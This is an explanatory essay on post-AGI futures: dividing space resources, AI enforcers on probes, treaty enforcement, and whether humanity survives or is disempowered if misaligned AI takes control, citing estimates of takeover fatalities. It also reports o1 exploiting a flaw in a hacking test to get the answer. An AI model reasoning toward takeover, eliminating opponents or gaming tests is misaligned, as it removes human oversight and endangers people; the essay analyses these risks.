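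A slow transition also has political disadvantages. American telephone companies automated the work of switchboard operators between about 1920 and 1940, and many operators moved to worse-paid jobs. Imas fears that AI might displace people just as gradually, without causing an emergency that forces governments to act. During the COVID pandemic, governments quickly approved large payments. A sudden arrival of AGI in 2028 might produce a similar response, which would help people who had lost their income. But it would come too late to create the audits and shared controls that prevent a coup, which have to be working before AI replaces the people who could refuse to take part in one.

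## Could the first mover take the resources of space, and could they be divided in advance?

Unlike most valuable things on Earth, almost nothing in space has an owner or a government that protects or taxes it. The first company or country to get there could therefore take resources that belong to nobody. For the same reason, people still have a chance to agree on how to divide those resources before there are owners to object.

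### Why space could matter within decades

At the pace of the last fifty years, nobody would need rules for dividing the Sun's energy this century. But *The most important thing we'll ever do* argues that AI could fit a century of economic growth into a decade or less. If so, and if people might otherwise have developed space this century, they might do it within two decades. 80,000 Hours' *Space governance* considers a rise in launches from hundreds a year to hundreds a day.

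Companies have a commercial reason to start sooner, because a data centre in orbit would get stronger and almost constant sunlight. According to Forethought's *Will we put data centers in space?*, the idea depends on SpaceX's Starship rocket cutting launch costs to about $100 a kilogram. When SpaceX went public in June 2026, Musk announced plans for orbital data centres and 100,000 satellites, which Phenomenal World's *Orbital Enclosure* (2026) calls far-fetched.

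Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* warns that a single country or company could use unowned resources in the solar system to turn a temporary technological lead into permanent superiority. The Sun gives off about two billion times as much energy as reaches Earth, so even a thousandth of its output would be about two million times all the sunlight that falls on Earth.

But being first may not bring such an advantage. McClintock, Langeland and Spirtas, in *First Mover Typology for the Space Domain*, complain that military planners often talk about first movers without defining the term and take the advantage for granted. A first mover might lead in different ways, by having more rockets, better orbits, an earlier start in building factories from local materials, or the power to keep others out.

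### Rockets and orbits

SpaceX could give the United States around 99% of the world's launch capacity once Starship is flying, according to Forethought's November podcast episode *Space, AI, and US Launch Dominance (with Avi Parrack and Tom Davidson)* (2026). Fox (2025) explains in *China's Reusable Rocket Surge* that cheap, frequent access to orbit matters because it lets a country replace lost satellites and test new equipment at scale.

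Closing a 99-to-1 lead takes 6.6 doublings, so rivals that doubled their launch capacity every 18 months would need about ten years to catch up if the United States stood still. But launch dominance has changed hands before. *Shaping the U.S. Space Launch Market* (O'Connor and Curlee, 2025) recounts how a single firm, the United Launch Alliance, dominated the American market in the mid-2000s. SpaceX had not yet reached orbit at the time. China is now developing reusable rockets, and AGI could help its engineers as much as it helps SpaceX's.

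Some places in space are scarce. The Belfer Center's *New Space Race* describes American and Chinese competition for the Moon's south pole, which probably has water ice, and argues that the first to arrive may influence who can use it later. Near the Sun, a latecomer could build inside the first mover's orbit and take its light. A panel at a tenth of Earth's distance from the Sun gets a hundred times as much light as one at Earth's distance, and it can shade panels further out. Heat limits how close panels can be to the Sun. A thin dark panel at a tenth of Earth's distance would reach about 770 °C, far too hot for today's solar cells. The advantage would go to the company with the most heat-resistant design, which might not be the one that started first.

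### Machines that build machines

Rockets would matter less if machines in space could make more machines from asteroids or lunar rock, because most of the mass would not have to be launched from Earth. If two competitors have the same technology and their equipment doubles every *d* years, the one that starts *L* years earlier will have 2^(*L*/*d*) times as much equipment as the other.

| Equipment doubles every | Ratio after a one-year head start | Ratio after a four-year head start |
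|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 1.15 | 1.7 |
| 1 year | 2 | 16 |
| 6 months | 4 | 256 |
| 1 month | 4,096 | about 280 trillion |

Suppose a company spends $500 million on its first machines, and they double in number every six months. A rival that starts four years later would have to spend $128 billion to catch up, and might not be able to launch that much equipment at any price.

The same arithmetic reduces the value of having more rockets. A country with 99 times the launch capacity can send 99 times as much starting equipment, but if the equipment doubles every month, a rival can make up for that by starting seven months earlier. Launch capacity would matter more if the machines needed parts from Earth. If computer chips made up 1% of each machine's mass and factories in space couldn't make them, the machines' total mass could never exceed 100 times the mass of the chips delivered from Earth.

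Rivals might also notice too late. In Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg's plan for building a Dyson sphere out of Mercury, collecting the material takes 31 years, but 99% of it comes in the last four. Until then, the project could pass for an ordinary mining operation. Thin solar panels are hard to see edge-on, and the Sun's glare hides anything on its far side.

A long secret head start is still unlikely. Nobody has built a machine that can copy itself from raw rock, and developing one would take a large research effort that other governments would probably notice. Anyone who had such machines could also use them on Earth, where rivals would see the results. Once competitors understood the table above, they would be very reluctant to wait a year before starting. The lead would then be months, which is decisive only if the number of machines doubles very quickly.

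### Keeping others out

The first mover might make a small lead permanent by stopping others from reaching space. Parrack and Davidson discuss whether the United States could do this. Its planned missile shield, Golden Dome, includes interceptors in orbit, and an interceptor that can destroy a missile as it climbs could presumably destroy a cargo rocket too. Rivals could respond by jamming or hacking the interceptors, attacking them with ground-based lasers, or striking American launch sites. An effective shield might also make a rival's nuclear weapons useless, which would give that rival a strong reason to act before the shield was ready. Parrack expects the United States to build the ability to exclude others but refrain from using it.

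A weaker country might try to deny space to everyone by filling the orbits around Earth with debris. Those orbits already hold nearly 15,000 tons of artificial objects, according to Forethought's *Could Space Debris Block Access to Outer Space?* As debris increases, sending extra rockets soon stops working as a defence. If debris destroyed half of all rockets, a country would need two launches on average to get one through. With ten times as much debris, it would need about a thousand, because each rocket would have to survive the same risk ten times over. But shielding could stop the smaller fragments, so a rich country could probably still get through.

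Equipment already in space would be vulnerable at first. A participant in the discussion of *Space colonization and scientific discovery could be mandatory for successful defensive AI* suggests that a superintelligence on Earth could wreck a huge structure there with a much cheaper projectile. Millions of separate panels would be a harder target, and if they kept multiplying, their owner would eventually have far more energy than anyone on Earth.

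Defence is probably easier than attack between stars. An attacker 100 light years away sees its target as it was a century ago, and its weapons need at least another century to arrive, so it has to overcome defences at least 200 years newer than the ones it can see. If defenders have this advantage, the first to settle a star system may keep it indefinitely, so the initial division of the stars would be very hard to change.

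### Could the contest end on Earth?

Space resources may not affect which country dominates if one has already won on Earth. Industry could grow about 8,000-fold before it needed all the sunlight that reaches the planet. Under Forethought's growth formula, a country that starts with 60% of world output would dominate the rest after growing only a hundredfold, long before it reached that limit, and it would also control every launch site.

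The outcome is less certain if rivals copy each other's technology and stay roughly level. Parrack and Davidson ask whether an American lead in space could compensate for China pulling ahead on Earth during an industrial explosion. It might, but only if China allowed the launches. A country strong enough to win on Earth can usually attack launch sites, so space gives a weaker country a second chance mainly when it can still deter such an attack. In that case, power on Earth would still be divided, and a treaty about space would be most likely to matter.

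### What existing law covers

Article II of the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids countries to appropriate outer space, the Moon or other celestial bodies, whether by claiming sovereignty, by using or occupying them, or by any other means. It doesn't mention extracted material. Reason's *Space Is an Opportunity To Rethink Property Rights* explains that some people read the treaty as banning all appropriation, while others think the ban covers only empty space and the celestial bodies themselves. On the second reading, a company can't own a lunar crater but can own the ice it extracts there. The treaty also requires free access to all areas of celestial bodies, so it is unclear whether the company could fence off its mine.

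The Moon Treaty of 1979 more specifically bans property in "natural resources in place." O'Brien, in *Beyond UNISPACE*, infers from this wording that people may own resources once they have removed them. But few countries have joined the treaty, and the United States, Russia and China have not.

The United States adopted the permissive reading in a 2015 law that lets its citizens own and sell what they extract. It promoted the same reading through the Artemis Accords, non-binding principles it launched in 2020. Signatories affirm that extracting resources is not in itself national appropriation. They also accept temporary "safety zones" around a site, where operators should avoid interfering with each other. China and Russia have not signed.

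Lawyers developed the distinction between a body and its resources with small mines in mind. Self-copying machines could take an entire asteroid apart, and their owner would then have all the material without having claimed the asteroid. A company that put solar panels around the Sun would not have to claim any celestial body, and spacecraft have used sunlight for decades without legal objections. On the permissive reading, one company could probably legally take most of the useful energy in the solar system.

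### The UN's pace and the AGI forecasts

*Space Resources and the Anatomy of Consensus at COPUOS* (Ünüvar, 2026) describes how a working group of the UN Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space is drafting principles on space resources. The group has been refining the principles since March 2025. It produced a series of drafts in April 2026, and in September its chair, Steven Freeland, issued a consolidated version for countries to negotiate. The group held the first of six meetings on 24 September, with all six planned before the committee's legal subcommittee convenes in April 2027.

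Even if the talks succeed, the principles will not be binding. The Outer Space Treaty also grew out of a non-binding declaration, which the UN adopted in December 1963. The treaty took effect almost four years later, in October 1967. At the same pace, if countries agreed on the new principles in April 2027, a binding treaty would take effect in early 2031. That would be two decades before the LEAP experts' median date for AGI, but about three years too late if AI surpasses top experts by the end of 2027, as Lifland and colleagues think it may.

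Governments can move faster when fewer of them have to agree. *Carving up the future* gives the example of Spain and Portugal, which negotiated a treaty dividing the Americas within 15 months of Columbus's return in 1493. They had no maps and didn't agree on whether he had found a new continent. The people who lived there took no part. The United States and China could perhaps divide space just as quickly, and with as little regard for everyone else.

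A delay might be easier to negotiate than a full set of property rules. *How to make the future better* discusses postponing settlement, banning claims or requiring multilateral approval for them. A ban would leave the hard questions until people may understand them better. But it would hurt the leading country most, so that country would agree only if it valued stability more than its lead.

### Shares for everyone in *AI 2040*

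*AI 2040*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, recommends a course of action rather than predicting what will happen. In it, the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040, and people then decide how to divide the universe. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the group left the division of the universe to an epilogue and a supplement because it worried that talk of auctioning galaxies would put off policymakers in Washington.

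In the epilogue of *AI 2040*, each person receives tickets to space resources worth about a ten-billionth of the reachable universe. If the reachable universe holds as much matter as 20 billion galaxies like ours, that is about two galaxies each. People can sell their tickets, though the supplement suggests a waiting period first. Owners may run their territory as they like, within rules that forbid slavery and torture.

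One proposal in the supplement would divide space in stages, allocating 10% of the resources now, 10% in a century, 10% in a millennium and so on. On that schedule, 70% would still be unassigned after a thousand years, so one early mistake could affect only a small part of the total. Another would reserve 10% for people who behaved altruistically. The group worries that if people expect bargaining power to determine the division, they will spend the intelligence explosion competing for position when they should be cooperating to reduce its risks.

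The altruism reward would probably do little to prevent this. A judge would have to tell real altruism from faked altruism, and people who expected a reward would get good at faking it. Someone afraid of ending up with nothing would also find it safer to accumulate wealth than to do good and hope for a reward.

The ban on torture requires somebody to decide which digital minds can suffer and what counts as suffering. The group expects superintelligent AI to help with these definitions. A rule against brainwashing would be harder to write than a rule against slavery. Readers discussing *AI 2040* asked, for example, what would stop settlers from telling an AI to keep them and their descendants faithful to a religion forever.

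The plan gives shares to people, but negotiators may prefer to give them to countries. Foresight Institute's *Space development property rights legal considerations* criticises a precedent in radio frequencies, where each country was allocated equal slots and small nations got large amounts of bandwidth to sell. With equal shares of space per country, a citizen of Tuvalu would have over 100,000 times as much as a citizen of India. Basing each country's share on its population would avoid this, but would still give an autocrat permanent control over the share of everyone in the country.

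### Should people be able to sell their share?

Equal claims to galaxies may not stay equal if people can sell them. In the 1990s the Russian government gave every citizen vouchers for a share of the national wealth. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) recounts that most people were struggling with hyperinflation and knew little about shares, so they sold their vouchers almost immediately for trivial sums. A small number of insiders ended up with most of the wealth. If people sold their galaxies in the same way, ownership of the universe would permanently reflect how money was distributed when AGI arrived.

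The poorest would still be extremely rich by today's standards, but they might live much shorter lives than the richest. Unlike a second mansion, which adds little to a life, more energy can keep a person or a digital mind going for longer, so someone with 1,000 galaxies could live up to 1,000 times as long as someone with one. The prospect of such inequality could also do harm before AGI arrives, because people who expect their present wealth to determine their share forever have a strong reason to take reckless risks and to oppose safety measures that would delay their income.

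The amount that would change hands depends on the price. Suppose buyers spend 1% of the world's roughly $400 trillion of wealth, or $4 trillion, on ten billion equal shares.

| Average price of a share | Shares the buyers get |
|---|---|
| $400 | 100% |
| $4,000 | 10% |
| $40,000 | 1% |

One reader of *AI 2040* doubts that there is enough money on Earth to persuade more than a small minority to sell. That is plausible if people understand what they own and don't need the money. The Russians who sold their vouchers needed it badly, whereas *AI 2040* has everyone receiving a dividend worth $1.6 million a year by 2035, before anybody divides up space. The voucher comparison therefore applies less to the full plan than to one with the tickets but no dividend. But AI could also make the buyers much richer. If their budget were a hundred times larger, they could buy every share at $40,000.

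One remedy is to make the shares inalienable, meaning that nobody could sell them, lease them for a thousand years or borrow against them. Most countries already ban the sale of kidneys, and Americans can't transfer their right to Social Security payments. Owners could still hire a company to mine their territory and send the output home, though courts would have to decide when a very long mining contract amounted to a sale.

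A complete ban would also prevent useful trades, such as someone who wants a secure income selling part of an uncertain claim to someone more willing to take risks. Forethought suggests letting people trade only a limited share of their claim, such as 10%. Even if everyone then sold the maximum to a single buyer, 90% of the resources would stay with their original holders. The limit would protect people from their worst decisions while still allowing some beneficial trades.

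Another remedy is to leave most of space unallocated. People could divide everything within 1,000 light years now, then decide about each further 1,000 light years through a process open to everyone alive at the time. The first region contains only about one in 10,000 of the Milky Way's stars. No spacecraft could reach the next region for a thousand years, so people would have time to correct mistakes before allocating it.

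Later rounds would reward people who made copies of themselves. If one of ten billion people created a million digital copies before a round with equal shares, that person's share would grow almost a millionfold. *Splitting the Sun Equally*, which proposes equal slices of sunlight, notes the same problem. Governments could count all copies as one person, but copies that had lived apart for a thousand years would have a fair claim to be different people. A single count of everyone alive today avoids the problem but excludes everyone born later.

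The proposal to divide sunlight is more modest than dividing galaxies and could matter sooner. If the sun's output were split among ten billion people, each person's slice would supply about 1,900 times as much energy as all of humanity uses today. People who used more than their slice would pay the owners of the other slices they used. The proposal depends on solar panels being hard to hide, as a large swarm would be, but a small swarm far from Earth would be easier to hide.

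### An enforcer on every probe

Rules about distant stars are useless if nobody can enforce them there. If settlers in one galaxy conquered another, their neighbours might not find out for millions of years, and might then choose not to intervene. One proposed solution is to put a superintelligent enforcer on every probe that leaves the solar system. *AI 2040*'s supplement mentions this idea briefly, and Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) develops it. The name comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick's "nightwatchman state", a government that only protects people and property and enforces contracts.

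Forethought is mainly concerned about harms that one settlement could inflict on all the others, or that the others would be powerless to stop:

- Settlers might waste enormous amounts of energy racing each other to unclaimed stars.
- A reckless experiment might set off a hypothetical process called vacuum decay, which would destroy all matter in a bubble growing at the speed of light.
- A cruel civilisation might create astronomical numbers of suffering minds.

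Rare events become almost certain in a large enough civilisation. If one star system in a million ever did something like trigger vacuum decay, a billion settled systems would produce about a thousand cases. Punishment can't undo vacuum decay, so an enforcer has to prevent it.

Each enforcer would keep enough power to overrule everyone else in its star system. It would monitor large industrial sites, audit how people used computers, and let probes leave only if they carried a copy of the enforcer. Enforcers could also make long-distance trade possible. Someone on Earth might agree to use some resources for a purpose valued by someone in the Andromeda galaxy, in exchange for a similar favour. News of cheating would take over two million years to arrive, but an enforcer at each end could check that both kept their promises. Legitimate authorities could send the enforcers new rules, for example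 after a vote or the discovery of a new danger. Outside its narrow remit, each enforcer would leave people to govern themselves.

Forethought raises serious objections to its own proposal. A code that is too broad or too hard to change could block moral progress forever, while one that is too narrow or too easy to change would leave loopholes. The surveillance would also conflict with some people's ideas of freedom and privacy.

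A flaw in the enforcer would be as dangerous as the harms it prevents. If all enforcers share a design that has a 1% chance of a fatal bug, there is a 1% chance that every settlement is at risk. With 50 independent designs, the chance that at least one has such a bug rises to 39%, but each bug affects only a fiftieth of the settlements. Using many designs therefore limits the damage from local oppression or cruelty, but it makes vacuum decay more likely, because a single unguarded settlement could cause it.

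Enforcers could switch themselves off once the expansion of the universe had carried the galaxies too far apart to affect each other. That would stop a disaster in one galaxy from reaching the rest, but it would not prevent suffering. Forethought says it would probably oppose the scheme unless developers could strongly guarantee that an enforcer would enforce only the narrow code. Nobody can guarantee this for today's AI systems, which is a good reason to delay the probes.

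### Would an early agreement bind the winner?

Rivals have a reason to share if they are uncertain who will win. Forethought imagines that the United States and China each have an even chance of ending up with 10,000 units of resources or 1. If each side values every tenfold increase equally, the gamble is worth as much to it as a guaranteed 100 units, which is midway between 1 and 10,000 on that scale. An agreement to split the resources evenly would give each side 5,000.

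The same calculation shows why the agreement might not last. A country with a probability *p* of winning values the gamble at 10^(4*p*) units, which exceeds 5,000 once *p* passes about 92%. Suppose both sides sign when their chances are even, and one later becomes 95% sure of winning. It now values the gamble at about 6,300 units and would do better by breaking the agreement, unless breaking it would bring some other loss. Sanctions and a bad reputation won't worry a country that expects to dominate everyone else. A leader who valued the last galaxy as much as the first would have even less reason to share.

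The history of arms control gives little reason to expect an agreement dividing space to last. *Introducing Plan A* notes that Russia and the United States' New START treaty was suspended in 2023 and expired in 2026, and that the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 has lasted much longer, helped by a provision for review after 30 years, but Antarctica has never offered any country the chance to dominate the world.

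One way to make an agreement last is to prevent either side from getting far enough ahead to break it. Both could grow at the same rate, inspect each other and respond to small violations before they became large ones. The *AI 2040* scenario confines the fastest growth to special zones that all parties monitor, to stop one country from outgrowing the other. Monitoring would be much harder if a country could build the decisive technology in secret.

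AI could also help enforce the treaty. Each country could authorize AI systems to retaliate against violations, even when its leaders would rather back down. The two countries could instead build a joint military force controlled by AI systems that obey only the treaty. *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* proposes a similar enforcer on Earth that would keep the peace between countries and audit any AI powerful enough to challenge it. Forethought is more hopeful than not that some combination of such methods could work, though it admits that leaders may find them too strange or untested to trust.

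Private agreements depend on courts to enforce them. In most common-law countries, people generally can't sign away income from a contract that doesn't exist yet, so a promise to hand over half of one's future stars might be unenforceable. Even a completed sale could be reversed. If investors bought most of the galaxies for less than 1% of the world's wealth, a later government would be strongly tempted to declare the sale unfair and undo it.

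Agreements are most likely to survive if they take effect while several parties can still punish a violation, and if they leave nobody with enough power to ignore them afterwards. On a 2027 timeline, governments would have to design and test the AI systems that enforce an agreement within months, and they do not yet know how to verify such systems. If those systems had goals of their own, the treaty would give them the power it was supposed to divide.

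## What would be left to humanity if AI systems held control?

If AI systems with goals of their own took control and kept it, humanity's future would depend on whether the systems let people live and how many resources they left them.

Humanity might survive but never control more than a tiny share of the resources within reach, an outcome called permanent disempowerment. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, an essay on the discussion site LessWrong, argues that this is a likely result of building AGI soon with today's methods.

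### Why humanity might survive with almost nothing

The argument has four premises:

1. Humanity is the only known claimant to about four billion galaxies that spacecraft from Earth could reach.
2. AGI would be a rival claimant, and it would start on Earth itself rather than at an astronomical distance.
3. Once AI systems were far more powerful than people, keeping humanity alive and comfortable would cost them almost nothing.
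4. AI systems will probably have at least slight goodwill towards people, which is enough to make them pay a trivial cost but not to make them give up a large share of the galaxies.

The exact number of galaxies matters little. Some estimates are several times higher, and alien civilisations may already hold some of the galaxies, but the remainder would still be enormous. The claim that AGI would be a rival is less certain, because it depends on who directs the AGI. A system that did what people wanted would claim galaxies on their behalf, though perhaps for only a small group of people. The essay, however, is about AI systems that have interests of their own and can develop technology without human help.

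In the discussion below the essay, its author gave humanity about a 2% chance of getting a significant part of the cosmic endowment, a 20% chance of extinction, and a 1% chance of a future badly at odds with what people would want. That leaves about 77% for permanent disempowerment. These odds are one person's rough judgement and were not calculated.

A tiny share could still be large by today's standards. If each galaxy has 100 billion stars, a trillionth of four billion galaxies is 400 million stars. But AI systems willing to give up a trillionth of their resources to spare people might still leave humanity only Earth. The author expects life within such a share to be good, since a superintelligence could easily manage it well. But the share's size would limit how capable any human mind could become and, in the very distant future, how long people could live.

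### The cost of keeping people alive

AI systems that aimed to settle the universe would lose galaxies by waiting, because the universe's expansion keeps carrying more of them out of reach. The essay's estimate is one galaxy lost every few years, and the table is based on an assumed rate of one every three years.

| What the AI systems give up | Cost |
|---|---|
| The 800 gigawatts that eight billion human bodies run on | 0.002 trillionths of the Sun's output |
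| All the sunlight that falls on Earth | 450 trillionths of the Sun's output |
| One month's delay in expanding | 7 trillionths of the reachable galaxies |
| One year's delay in expanding | 80 trillionths of the reachable galaxies |

Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* similarly estimates that keeping people alive would probably delay the AI systems' industrial expansion by less than a month and use well under a billionth of their eventual resources.

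The kinds of survival that take the fewest resources to provide might not be worth much to the people concerned. AI systems could boil the oceans while people lived in shelters. They could also scan people's brains and run the scans as software, using perhaps a trillionth of their resources. The LessWrong essay concedes that a sufficiently stingy superintelligence could let everyone die and recreate humanity later from genetic data and internet archives, in which case humanity would continue without anyone alive today.

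Until the AI systems are secure, sparing people also carries a risk, because people could sabotage them or build a competing AI. Killing many people might therefore make a takeover safer. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants an international ban on superintelligence, asks in *But why would the AI kill us?* why an AI would leave clever opponents alive. In a reply, Paul Christiano put the chance that a takeover would involve billions of deaths at about 50%, rather than 99%.

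Soares adds that AI systems could burn living things for energy. By his rough recollection, the life on a square metre of land contains about ten times the energy that land receives from the sun in a day, so burning it would give the AI systems only about ten days' worth of solar energy.

Redwood Research combines these dangers into one estimate. If misaligned AI systems take over, it gives a 25% chance that everyone dies. In the other 75% of cases, it expects about 35% of people to die, so on average a takeover would kill about half of all people. The LessWrong author's 20% estimate for extinction can't be compared directly with the 25%, because it also covers futures in which AI systems never take over.

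### Would AI systems spare Earth a little sunlight?

In MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines AI systems building a Dyson sphere, which would leave Earth dark and frozen. They would give up only 0.000000045% of the Sun's output by leaving a gap for Earth's sunlight, but he argues that they still wouldn't do it. People often refuse favours that require them to give up almost nothing. The same fraction of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is $77, and Arnault won't send $77 to a stranger who asks for it.

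That figure assumes that the gap follows Earth around its orbit. If the panels couldn't move aside, the builders would have to leave a whole ring open and would lose about 0.004% of the output, which is nearly 100,000 times as much but still a small fraction.

People might not be able to buy the sunlight either. David Ricardo showed that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything, but his result doesn't guarantee that the weaker side's work is worth more than the resources that keep it alive. When cars replaced horses, many owners found that a horse's work was no longer worth the cost of its hay. Earth receives about 22 megawatts of sunlight per person. To keep that light through trade, the average person would have to produce something that AI systems valued more than whatever the systems could make with 22 megawatts.

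Readers of *The Sun is big* pointed out that Arnault has given around $100 million to charity. That is 0.06% of his fortune, over a million times the fraction in Yudkowsky's example. One thought he would probably pay $77 to save an alien species from extinction. Another noted that humanity would be asking to keep something it already had, which is easier to grant than a request for a gift.

A third reader doubted that humans would have any special claim, since a superintelligence might also have to consider other species and many earlier AI models. If a billion claimants each received as much sunlight as Earth does, together they would use 45% of the Sun's output.

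Yudkowsky meant the comparison to refute only one argument, that AI systems will leave Earth alone because the Solar System is so big. It does refute that argument, because AI systems that place no value on human survival would not give up even a small amount of resources for it. But it is weak evidence about how AI systems that place some value on human survival would act.

### How much goodwill is enough

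The LessWrong post argues that AI systems may have slight goodwill towards people because they learn from human writing and developers try, with some success, to give them decent values. People would probably not let a civilisation of intelligent octopuses die out if saving it were safe and took few resources, and AI systems trained on human writing might treat people the same way. Redwood Research considers at least a small motivation to keep people alive about 85% likely. It gives a 20% chance that such a motivation would fail anyway, for example because the AI systems were impatient, were racing one another or never acted on it. That leaves a 68% chance (85% × 80%) that the motivation exists and keeps people alive. If the chance of even slight caring were no more than 10–15%, the result would be 12% at most.

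The form of an AI's goodwill may matter more than its strength. The same reader imagined an AI that counts each human death as a loss of 1 and each star it can use as a gain of 1,000. To save eight billion people, it would give up at most eight million stars. If a year's delay means losing a third of a galaxy, that would allow only about two hours of delay, so this AI probably wouldn't slow its expansion to spare people, as the reader thought it would. An AI that instead reserved a billionth of its resources for weaker beings could give up four galaxies, which would allow 12 years of delay. Both AIs could be described as caring slightly about people, but only the second would be likely to spare them.

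Many people's concern for others does not give way when the reward for harming them grows. They would not kill a neighbour for a bigger house, or even for a palace. Nobody knows whether training produces the same kind of concern in AI.

The goodwill would also have to last while AI systems designed their successors. If each generation had a 99% chance of passing it on, the chance that it survived 50 generations would be 61%. The LessWrong author expects competent AI systems to prevent this loss, and thinks they might halt work on superintelligence until they knew how to make it share their values, because a carelessly designed successor would threaten them as well. One reader found this unlikely and expected any AGI to push for faster progress.

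The behaviour of AI models in 2026 is weak evidence on this premise. Chatbots treat most users considerately, so training on human writing and human approval can produce considerate behaviour. But no model has ever been able to do without people, and a model that depends on human approval has a reason to seem kind whatever its goals are. A model could also treat people kindly without leaving them in charge. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of the actual use of AI assistants, examines how conversations may weaken users' control over their own beliefs, values or actions, which can happen without any hostility from the assistant. A more informative test would give a model the chance to pursue a trained goal against the interests of people who could neither reward it nor find out. Even that test would involve small stakes, and the result might not apply to the model's successors.

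### Keeping humans for trade or reputation

AI systems might have selfish reasons to keep people alive. They may one day meet alien civilisations or other AI systems that care about humanity and would pay for its survival. One reader of Yudkowsky's essay compared humanity to an inherited work of art that costs a dollar a year to store, which an owner who may not like it could keep in case a buyer turns up.

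Storage takes so few resources that even a small chance of a sale could justify it. If keeping people takes a billionth of the AI systems' resources and the chance of ever meeting a buyer is one in a million, the buyer has to offer more than a thousandth of those resources for storage to be worthwhile. That is a lot to offer for a powerless species, since the buyer could create any number of other happy beings instead. The AI systems could also keep only recordings of people's brains to sell, which most people would not consider survival.

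Sparing humanity might also help AI systems show others that they can be trusted. A billionaire who betrayed his own mother would find it harder to make deals, and AI systems that killed their creators might seem untrustworthy to anyone they met later. They couldn't rule out such a meeting for millions of years. This reason applies only if those others think humans can be betrayed. If they see humans as part of the landscape, destroying humanity would tell them nothing about how the AI systems treat their equals.

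### Would AI systems seek resources at all?

Many human traditions praise moderation, and many people stop working once they have enough. An AI with similarly modest goals might use a few gigawatts and leave the rest of the Sun's output alone.

Yudkowsky replies that companies would not settle for such an AI. If OpenAI built a system that escaped into the woods with a solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would count it as a failure and build another. He also thinks training AI on ever harder problems makes it more persistent. In one hacking test, OpenAI's model o1 was supposed to break into a program that had failed to start. It found a second flaw in the test system, started a new copy of the program and made it print the answer.

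The o1 example is evidence that models can be very persistent with a task somebody gave them, but much weaker evidence that they would go on collecting resources after the task was done. Even if most would stop, a few that did not could be enough. If each of 20 independent AI systems had a 10% chance of aiming to expand without limit, the chance that at least one did would be 88%. The others might restrain it, as laws and police restrain ruthless people, so the outcome would depend partly on how well AI systems could cooperate. Those without that aim might still harm people as a side effect of doing something else.

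### Losing influence gradually

People could also lose control without any AI system trying to take it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies, cultures and states serve people partly because they need people to keep going. Even a culture needs living followers, so one that ruined its members would tend to disappear. Like votes and consumer choice, this dependence protects people, but it would weaken as AI took over the work people do.

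Losses in one area could then cause losses in another. For example, a government that gets most of its revenue from a few highly automated companies has less reason to listen to citizens who pay little tax, and more reason to pass the laws those companies want. AI-written news and entertainment might persuade people that this arrangement is natural. Each decision to hand over more work to AI could be reasonable, because the AI is faster and cheaper.

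The process could begin while most people still have jobs. *Who's in Charge?* predicts that people will compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with AI working alone. If such teams win business even though their AI assistants distort the human members' judgement, economic and cultural work could drift away from human values before AI has replaced anyone.

Tom Davidson accepts in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that people would stop earning wages, but not that they would all lose power. He argues that they would still own the capital, so they would receive the income from AI's work, and governments could tax AI systems' earnings. He expects great inequality among people, but he can't see why the heads of the leading states and AI companies would let themselves lose control if they had truthful AI advisers. He considers it about ten times less likely that everyone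 loses power to well-aligned AI than that power becomes extremely concentrated or that misaligned AI causes a catastrophe.

Ownership protects people only if their AI managers pass on the gains. Suppose AI systems effectively control 1% of all wealth, and the wealth they control grows by 40% a year while the wealth people control grows by 20%. After 30 years, the AI systems would control half. Such a wide gap in growth rates would probably mean that the managers were badly misaligned, as Davidson argues, or that the law let AI systems keep their profits.

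Kulveit replied that AI systems inside a government might be loyal to the institution rather than to its leader. British tax officials collect money in the King's name, but he has almost no say in how much they collect or what happens to it. Kulveit's co-author David Duvenaud told Wiblin that aristocrats, too, watched a huge new source of wealth appear and mostly failed to get a share of it.

A reader objected that kings did not lose their power so peacefully. The English beheaded Charles I and drove out James II, and the French beheaded Louis XVI. Later British kings gave up power partly because they knew what had happened to these earlier kings. On this reading, the history of monarchy resembles a violent AI takeover in a few countries followed by surrender in the rest.

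Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, similarly objects that gradual scenarios describe a society sliding towards disaster without serious opposition, whereas people usually react to new technology by organising, regulating it or fighting over it. He thinks the mere expectation of very powerful AI could cause a sudden political upheaval before the technology arrives. This is a good reason to doubt a smooth decline. But strikes and tax revolts work only while somebody needs the protesters' work or money, so resistance would have to come before most of the automation. *Preconditions of gradual disempowerment* questions whether institutions serve people well enough to correct their own mistakes even now.

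Some people might not mind losing control to AI systems. *The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy* describes a "peaceful human disempowerment" in which humanity's share of wealth and influence shrinks but people keep their rights and live safely alongside AI. If the economy grew a thousandfold while humanity's share of it fell to 1%, humanity would be ten times as rich as it is now.

According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), disempowerment is permanent only if people lose their influence and have no realistic way to get it back. A parliament that could still replace its AI systems would not be permanently disempowered. One that could no longer run or defend the country without those systems probably would be, even if it kept all its legal powers.

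## Which claims about humanity's future depend on what comes first?

People who write about humanity's long-term future often make four claims: a settlement on Mars would insure us against catastrophe, the future could hold astronomical numbers of human lives, AGI will make everyone rich, and we would lose too much by delaying AGI. Each claim rests on an assumption, often unstated, about the order of events or who will control the results.

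### Mars as a refuge

If a Mars settlement could survive without supplies from Earth, humanity would continue even if an asteroid strike or a nuclear war killed everyone on Earth. Garrett (2024) extends this argument to AI in *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare*. If AI destroyed the people on one planet, those on others could learn from the failure. People could also test advanced AI at isolated outposts without endangering everyone.

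A space settlement can protect humanity from a disaster on Earth only once it can supply itself. A colony that still imports computer chips or medicines might outlive Earth's factories by just a few years. If the city is ready in 2052, humanity will lack this protection for the next 25 years, and AGI may well arrive in that time. Garrett expects advanced AI to come before self-sustaining settlements in any civilisation, because AI improves with data and computing power, whereas space travel has to overcome limits on energy and materials as well as the harm that space does to human bodies. He thinks AI could surpass human intelligence within a few decades, while a self-sustaining settlement may take many decades or even centuries.

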